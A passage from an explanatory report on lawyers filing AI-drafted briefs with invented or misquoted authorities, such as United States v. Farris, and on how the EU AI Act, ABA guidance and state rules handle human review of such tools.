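A lawyer can also spend a long time on an AI draft and still not check its sources. *United States v. Farris* (2026), an opinion from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes in unusual detail how this happened. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a clean record over 40 years, was appointed by the court to represent John Farris. Farris had pleaded guilty but was appealing a decision to treat him more severely at sentencing for his leadership role in drug trafficking.

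A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant for lawyers, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on that draft for six hours. He told the court he had repeated the process for his reply brief. He had not used CoCounsel for an appeal before, and he said he was not familiar with it.

Every authority in the briefs was real, so searching for the citations would not have revealed a problem. But three quotations did not appear in the sources, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else. The briefs also misstated two precedents. Howe wrote that the court had reversed a similar decision in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. He cited *Anthony* as a case that lacked evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor. The court had ruled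 in his favour on a narrow question about counting that was irrelevant to Farris's appeal.

Opening the two cases and the sentencing guideline would have taken a few minutes. Howe said he had spent the six hours supplementing the draft, so he seems to have read it as an editor, asking whether the argument was persuasive. The false quotations made it more persuasive, so a reader asking that had little reason to check them. In Lijo's model, more checking time raises the chance of finding an error, but time spent improving the prose doesn't count as checking.

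The judges found the errors themselves. They first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The opinion mentions no objection from the prosecutors, who would normally have answered the first brief before Howe filed his reply.

In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to provide a copy of each cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. Although he admitted the errors promptly, the court denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris now needs a new lawyer and new briefs, which delays the decision on his sentence.

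The order for copies would work well as a routine step before filing. The copies would need to come from a legal database, because the lawyers in *Mata* answered a similar order with excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Howe's cases were real, so he would also have had to mark each quotation in the copies, which he could not have done for the three false quotations.

### Trusting a specialised tool

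Howe's mistake was easier to make because CoCounsel comes from Thomson Reuters, a trusted legal publisher. The company's *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* blames such errors on public AI tools, claims over 95% accuracy for professional ones, and recommends CoCounsel. It is not clear what the 95% measures. If it meant 5% of citations were wrong, about four out of five briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one error. The Sixth Circuit warned lawyers that they need to understand a tool's weaknesses even when a trusted provider sells it.

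In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, the October 2026 case from a federal court in New York, someone relied on Westlaw's AI without checking it. Demir refers only to the "author" of the filings, who may or may not have been a lawyer. Either way, the failure resembles Howe's.

In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a 2024 Texas case, a lawyer drafted a brief with one AI tool and then used Lexis AI to check it for errors, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. Lexis AI did not flag the invented cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,000 and take a course on AI in legal practice, according to Wilbur.

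This lawyer at least saw the need for a second check, but treated the lack of a warning as proof that the cases existed. An ordinary search of a case database would have been a better check, because it either finds the opinion or does not. AI checkers are more useful for questions that a search can't answer, such as whether an opinion supports a claim. Even then, someone should still read the opinion.

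### Shared drafts and late drafts

When several lawyers work on a brief, each may assume that another has checked the sources. This is especially likely with local counsel, who are admitted to a particular court and file documents there, often written by colleagues elsewhere. LoDuca had a similar role in *Mata*.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware ruling from November 2026 about a brief filed the year before. The court had discovered that AI had invented some of the authorities the brief cited. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

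It seems fair to treat a lawyer who accepts responsibility more gently, and a finding of misconduct is already serious for him. But when a draft arrives late, local counsel must either sign it unchecked or miss the deadline. The lawyers could avoid this by agreeing at the start of the case to give local counsel, say, two full days with every draft. If a draft arrived later than that, they would ask the court for more time or cut whatever he could not check.

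A lawyer can also blame colleagues he is supposed to supervise. Public Personnel Law's *Attorney sanctioned after including AI generated hallucinations in material submitted to the court* (2025) quotes a decision by Justice Joel Cohen of the New York State Supreme Court about a lawyer who filed a brief with an invented citation and quotations. When the other side asked for sanctions, he filed an opposing brief that contained several new inventions and blamed "inadequately supervised colleagues" for them. By then he knew that AI invents cases and that his opponent was checking. A general warning about AI is therefore unlikely to help much unless someone has the job of looking up each case.

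Howe had relied on unnamed staff to supervise the AI-generated work. The Sixth Circuit said that his staff could have fetched the cases, but that he was responsible for making sure the cases supported what he had written.

Time pressure probably also contributes. *Short Circuit Court*, an article by the law firm Cole Schotz, describes a hypothetical lawyer who checks most of the six citations in a brief, misses the one that AI invented and files the brief. If the lawyer checks four of the six at random, the chance of missing the invented one is one in three. A lawyer with time to check only four would do better to cut the other two, if the argument doesn't need them.

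It is hard to tell how much deadlines mattered in the other incidents. Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion, but in his letter Dietderich blamed the failure to follow policy. Howe had time to edit for six hours.

Cost can be an obstacle too, though it is often a poor excuse. Steven Feldman, a solo lawyer in New York, was defending the company Affable Avenue in a trademark lawsuit. When another lawyer in the case wrote to him about errors in a brief, Feldman replied that he had been unable to verify some citations because he had given up a research subscription that cost too much. He could have searched for the cases in CourtListener for free.

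Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that Feldman had three times filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. In February 2026 she concluded that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", and that she had to enter default judgment against his client, Affable Avenue (Law360, *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, 2026). Affable Avenue lost the lawsuit because of its lawyer's filings, without a ruling on whether it had infringed the trademark.

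### When opponents and judges miss errors too

Opponents found the errors in *Mata* and in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. They have good reason to look, because a false citation weakens the other side's case, but they may be no more careful themselves. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that in June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had been using AI to argue. If neither side checks its sources, only the judge and court staff are left to check them. The same problem arises when one side has no lawyer and cannot afford a research subscription.

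Judges make these mistakes too. Thomson Reuters reports that federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 because of errors from public AI tools such as ChatGPT, and Demir notes that judges' orders are now among the documented cases. Errors in a ruling can do more harm than errors in a brief because a ruling takes effect before either party can respond to it. The losing party has a reason to check the ruling and object, but the winning party may prefer to leave it alone. If neither objects, other lawyers may later cite it as authority.

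Invented cases can get into the databases that lawyers use to check citations. When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the text of the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion, watermarked as not for citation. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the text and added links from its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. A law librarian alerted contacts at the databases the next morning, though he doubts his messages made much difference. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger.

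Consultancies usually have no opponent or judge to examine their work. Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly generated. Yuvaraj sees this as a prototype for negligence claims against lawyers who give clients faulty AI-generated advice. A partial refund returns some of the fee, but it doesn't undo any decisions already made based on the report.

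A client can find such errors more easily by asking for the relevant passage from each source along with the report, and checking a random sample before paying. If 5% of the references in a long report were wrong, a sample of 59 would include at least one wrong reference about 95% of the time. This check would catch invented sources and false quotations, but a client who lacks the expertise to write the report might still miss a flaw in its reasoning.

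### Which lawyers file these documents

Most of the lawyers whom courts have caught work alone or in small firms. At Stanford University, Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. In each one, the court or the opposing lawyers had found inaccuracies in a lawyer's filing that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. She left out another 160 cases in which people represented themselves. Some of the 114 cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices:

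| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer working alone | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases. Court records identified the AI tool in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and Lexis's tools in three.

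Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these practices would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Similarly, ChatGPT may lead the list because more lawyers use it. Comparing risk would require the number of AI-assisted filings from each size of firm and with each tool, which nobody has counted.

Small firms have fewer people to share the checking. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, too little support and personal problems that compete for a lawyer's attention. A lawyer working alone has no second reviewer, so a required step would have to be simple, such as saving a copy of each case before filing.

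Large firms can afford more review, but the incidents show they don't always do it. Pfefferkorn found no cases at firms with 701 to 1,000 lawyers, a range that probably includes Sullivan & Cromwell. Richards Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm, has also apologised to a court for AI errors and asked it not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

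Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them was criticised in four cases within 30 days. Getting caught may not have changed their habits, or some of them may have filed the later documents before anyone criticised the first, since courts take time to respond.

### What the public incidents leave out

These incidents and Charlotin's totals include only errors that someone noticed and made public. In July 2025, when Charlotin had found 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). If an opponent points out a false citation and the lawyer quietly corrects it, there may be no court decision recording the error.

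Incident databases also omit errors that reviewers catch before filing. Suppose two firms each let five invented citations reach a court in a year. Reviewers at the first firm caught another 95, while reviewers at the second caught another five. Their detection rates are 95% and 50%, but the two firms look the same in the database. The first firm had ten times as many invented citations to catch because it uses AI much more or has a worse tool.

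The causes are uncertain for the same reason. Several of these incidents involved a late draft or an ignored policy, but lawyers often receive drafts late, and most of those drafts may turn out fine. Measuring how much a deadline raises the risk would require comparing rushed filings with others, including those without errors. The incidents are better evidence of which steps failed. Howe did not check his quotations against the cases, and that check would have exposed the errors whatever his reason for skipping it.

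A court could get a much better estimate by checking every citation in several hundred randomly chosen filings, much as Yin did for scientific references. This would miss errors that reviewers had already corrected, so law firms would also need to record what their reviewers catch. Sullivan & Cromwell already tracks which lawyers have completed its AI training. It would learn more about its safeguards by tracking how many wrong citations its reviewers find.

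## What the rules require, and whether they make the safeguards work

The rules that Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers broke were the firm's own, but legislators, courts and professional bodies now impose similar ones. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires both restricted scope and human review for some AI systems. In the United States, professional and court rules hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for checking it. There is very little evidence yet on whether either approach reduces errors.

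### How the EU AI Act turns a task boundary into a duty

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are high-risk because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, normally the company that develops the system, describes in its instructions, technical documents, sales material and other statements.

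Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid these duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. If a company's terms forbid courts to use its legal assistant, but its advertisement shows a judge drafting a ruling with it, the Commission would still treat the assistant as high-risk. It would also treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Vendors therefore have a reason to market their systems only for uses they have tested.

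Article 26 requires a "deployer", an organisation that uses a high-risk system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

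A deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties as well. A court that set up a general chatbot to draft judgments might therefore have to show that the chatbot was accurate enough for that task. This is a sensible way to deal with untested uses, because the organisation that introduces the new use has to test it.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to state how accurate the system was in testing. That would help users only if the figures were broken down by type of work. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand problem had no warning that it was unsuited to the task, and a single average would not have given them one. A legal tool that does much better on health law than on family law needs a separate figure for each.

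### Which legal tools are high-risk

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case, for example by drafting a ruling. It does the same for similar tools used in arbitration and other ways of settling disputes outside court. The Commission confirms in its draft that this provision does not cover tools for the parties and their lawyers, so a system that drafts a brief is usually not high-risk.

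The difference makes sense because errors in a ruling can do more harm. But nearly all the incidents since *Mata* involved the parties' own filings, so this part of the Act would not have applied to them even if they had happened in Europe.

The Commission gives many examples of tools for courts:

| What the tool does | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions, including in small claims | High-risk |
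| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Finds cases by keyword or general area of law | Not high-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts new claims and recommends whether the court should admit them | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft without changing its content | Exempt |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |

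Under Article 6, paragraph 3, a system with a purpose listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents, or a preparatory task, such as indexing a file. It may improve the result of work a person has already completed. Or it may look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable someone is, never qualifies for an exemption.

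Providers decide for themselves whether they meet a condition, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, according to the law firm Cooley, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. That was a good decision, because without a register outsiders would struggle to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

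Under Article 6, restricting a system to a narrower task can mean lighter rules. But the test is how much the system influences a decision, not how often it makes mistakes. The Commission would not accept a tool as merely procedural if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because the labels involve a judgment about the case. A tool that gives a specific recommendation is not preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision.

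The Los Angeles assistant for default judgments would probably be high-risk under this approach, because it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement. A version that only found and highlighted the relevant passages would have a much better claim to an exemption. It might also keep much of the time savings, as the earlier experiment with highlighted complaints suggests.

But exempt tools can still do harm. A search tool that misses a page may affect a decision as much as a bad recommendation would, because a judge who sees nine highlighted passages may not look for a tenth. The breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI gave no prompt made a similar mistake. The Commission notes that transcription errors may affect people's fundamental rights, but it leaves transcription tools outside the high-risk class because they don't analyse the evidence. A court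 should test such tools even though this part of the Act doesn't require it.

The Commission is stricter about agents. If several components together influence a decision in a high-risk area, the provider must assess them as one system, even if each component would be exempt on its own. Providers also have to test agents this way.

### Human review does not lower the risk class

In its draft, the Commission rejects the argument that a system is low-risk because a person checks every output. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether that purpose is on the high-risk list. It can support an exemption, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. If a system is high-risk, human oversight is one of the duties that apply.

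Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk and the system's level of autonomy. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, to stop the system safely, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice misled the physicians in the first trial in Pakistan despite their training in AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the system's design and the context in which people use it. The paper also examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. An inspector can easily check that a warning appears on the screen, but not whether a tired clerk is still thinking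 about it after dozens of cases.

A detection rate measured with planted errors is easier to verify. Article 14 does not specifically require one, but an authority could reasonably ask for it as evidence that oversight is effective.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because a second check adds little if it isn't independent. No similar rule applies to AI that helps judges.

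In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for the intended use that its manufacturer states. Clearance to flag possible strokes on a scan does not cover finding tumours, although doctors can generally use a device in other ways on their own judgment. But a 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from device regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, and it now generally tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. American law therefore treats the chance to review as a reason to regulate less, which is nearly the opposite of the Commission's position. Explanations can help a doctor spot a mistake, but the experiments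 with radiologists and GPT-4 show that doctors often accept wrong advice even when it comes with reasons.

### When the European rules will apply

The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including tools for courts, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

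If a system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply only after its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installs a drafting tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

The delay was mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development. Those standards could make the oversight duty much more useful if they specified how to measure whether overseers catch errors.

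The Commission's guidelines, which the Act required by 2 February 2026, are late too. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the details could still change. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably start from them, and a provider that disagrees with them would need a good explanation.

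### What American lawyers have to check

American legal ethics rules hold lawyers responsible for their work, whatever tools they use. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, applied them to generative AI in its *Formal Opinion 512* of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators and courts often look to the ABA for guidance. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas may need to check less than one who uses it to research the law. Lawyers must review any output that goes to a court, including the citations, and correct the errors.

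The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Setting a good task boundary requires similar testing, but the ABA does not suggest a sample size. By the 3/k rule, 30 summaries without an error would rule out only error rates above about 10%, and the sample would have to resemble the rest of the contracts.

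The ABA also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general one, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. That advice now looks risky. Specialised tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT in the 2025 Vals AI comparison, and Howe had used one in *Farris*. A lawyer should reduce her checking only if tests of the tool on the task at hand justify it.

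Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for the time she spends entering information into an AI tool and checking its draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee earns nothing extra for checking, so she has more reason to cut it short.

Several states have made the duty to check more explicit or proposed doing so. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules in late May 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty in its rule on honesty towards courts, according to Demir. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of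 generative AI, and these must address hallucinations. This matters because judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers.

These rules would catch different errors. All three verification rules cover invented cases. The Texas proposal also mentions quotations, so it would clearly have covered the three false ones in Howe's briefs. A lawyer might argue that a real case cited for the wrong point is "accurately cited" under the Florida rule if the name, volume and page are right. None of the rules, as described, would help much with a brief that leaves out the best argument.

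A professional rule such as California's binds only lawyers, while a rule on filings can also bind people who represent themselves. People without lawyers account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Many of them can't afford a research subscription, so they may sign the statement without being able to check everything it covers. Courts could help by putting a link to CourtListener, which is free, on the form.

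Such certificates may remind some lawyers to look up each case, and their specific wording leaves lawyers less room to claim that they misunderstood the duty. Lawyers could object that the certificates add nothing, because a lawyer's signature in federal court already certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and LoDuca signed in *Mata* without opening the cases. The Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped it the following year. A rule that required marked copies of the cited passages would probably work better, because a lawyer can sign a false statement in a second.

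### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that many oversight rules wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies from around the world that rely on people to do this, and the research it reviews suggests that people are bad at it. They often follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse.

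Green argues that such rules can be harmful, not just ineffective. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who checks its output, and the public may then accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected. The economist Johannes Walter made a similar point to the privacy association IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He said that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

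The evidence partly supports Green's first claim. Wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But the law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes, so people can oversee some systems reasonably well.

Much of the difference may depend on what the reviewer can check. Many of the algorithms in Green's field make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't check a risk score against what the defendant will later do, so she can only replace the prediction with her own. But a lawyer can look up the case that an AI tool cites. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against oversight of predictions than against a duty to check citations. Omissions fall somewhere in between, because a reviewer can find them but needs much longer to do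 so.

His second claim is harder to test because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected without the promise of human review. The American exemption for medical software shows how that promise can make a tool easier to introduce, since the possibility of a doctor's review helps exempt some products from regulation. The Commission's draft avoids this problem because human review doesn't affect whether a purpose is classed as high-risk. But Article 14 still relies on overseers once a system is in use, and a provider might satisfy it with well-designed controls and a warning.

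Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people from government decisions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

This is also the best reply to his criticism of human review, because it requires an institution to demonstrate the reviewer's ability. The Los Angeles experiment is a good example of the evidence he asks for. A small law firm could not run a trial like that, but a vendor or regulator could run one for many firms.

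Public approval for every tool would be slow, though, and existing processes also produce errors, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles showed. If a new tool has to pass a test, unaided staff should take the same test. Otherwise a court might keep a worse process because nobody has measured it.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can end up with the blame, even if they had little real control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Public accounts focused on their mistakes,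 although automation had left them with little practice for such a situation.

A later case fits her argument. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking away from the road, but her job was to watch a system that usually needed no help, which is a task people do badly.

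This applies only partly to lawyers. Howe lost his payment and his client over a draft from CoCounsel, and the court did not punish Thomson Reuters. But Howe had far more control than Vasquez and ample time to check the quotations, so it was fair to hold him responsible. If the company's marketing encouraged too much trust, that would be a reason to hold the company responsible as well, but not to excuse Howe.

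The worry is more serious for people with less control. The research attorneys in Los Angeles already have only about four minutes for each request. If the court gave them an AI assistant and even less time, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing a defect, because the managers who set the pace would have made careful review impossible. The local counsel in Delaware, who received a brief at the last minute, had some control. He could have refused to file it, but that would have hurt the client considerably.

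Naming a responsible person still has advantages. Someone who expects to answer for an error has a reason to look for it, and a client harmed by one knows whom to complain about or sue. A professional can also lose their licence, a penalty that can't be applied to software. The SRA relied on this when it made named solicitors responsible for everything Garfield produces and required the firm to carry insurance. An insurer also has a reason to ask about error rates, because it pays more in claims when they are high.

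These advantages depend on the person having enough time, information and authority to reject the output. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to give overseers authority, support and training. A court or regulator investigating an error could ask how many items the reviewer had to check that day and whether anyone had measured the tool's error rate. If the workload was impossible, most of the blame should go to the organisation that set it.

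### Do sanctions and certificates reduce errors?

No study seems to have measured whether sanctions or certificates reduce AI errors in court filings. Demir notes that appellate courts now respond to unverified citations with fines, orders to pay fees and referrals for discipline, but that recorded cases have kept growing. That growth is weak evidence against sanctions, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too. If AI-assisted filings tripled while recorded cases doubled, the share of those filings with a recorded error would fall by a third.

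The slower pace of new cases in 2026 is equally weak evidence that the rules work. Sanctions may have made lawyers more careful, but Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and tools.

In Lijo's model of checking, sanctions could in principle make review worthwhile by raising a reviewer's expected loss from an escaped error. A reviewer who counts only her own loss, equivalent to one hour, has no reason to check unless at least 10% of drafts contain an error. Suppose a sanction adds a loss equivalent to 100 hours through hearings, lost fees and damage to her reputation. If courts punish one escaped error in 20, her expected loss per escaped error rises to six hours, and checking becomes worthwhile once about 1.4% of drafts contain an error. If they punish only one in 200, the threshold is still above 6%.

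In this model, raising the chance of detection has the same effect as raising the penalty by the same factor. Raising detection is probably better, because a court that finds more errors can also correct them before they affect a ruling. But lawyers may not calculate this way. Feldman, for example, kept filing false citations after other people had pointed them out.

Evidence on compulsory checks in other fields gives little reason to expect certificates to work. The nurses in the children's hospital nearly always did the required double-check, but it made no measurable difference. A lawyer could also sign Florida's statement out of habit. There will be no evidence on the effect of the European duties until they start, but courts could measure their current error rates in the meantime for comparison.

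Florida's rule change in May 2026 offers a good opportunity to find out sooner. Researchers could take random filings from before and after the change, look up every citation, and do the same in a state that kept its old rules. The comparison state matters because AI tools were improving at the same time. If 2% of filings contained an invented citation before the change and 1% did afterwards, researchers would need roughly 2,300 Florida filings from each period to have a good chance of detecting the fall. An automated checker could screen the citations first, so people would need to confirm only those it flagged.
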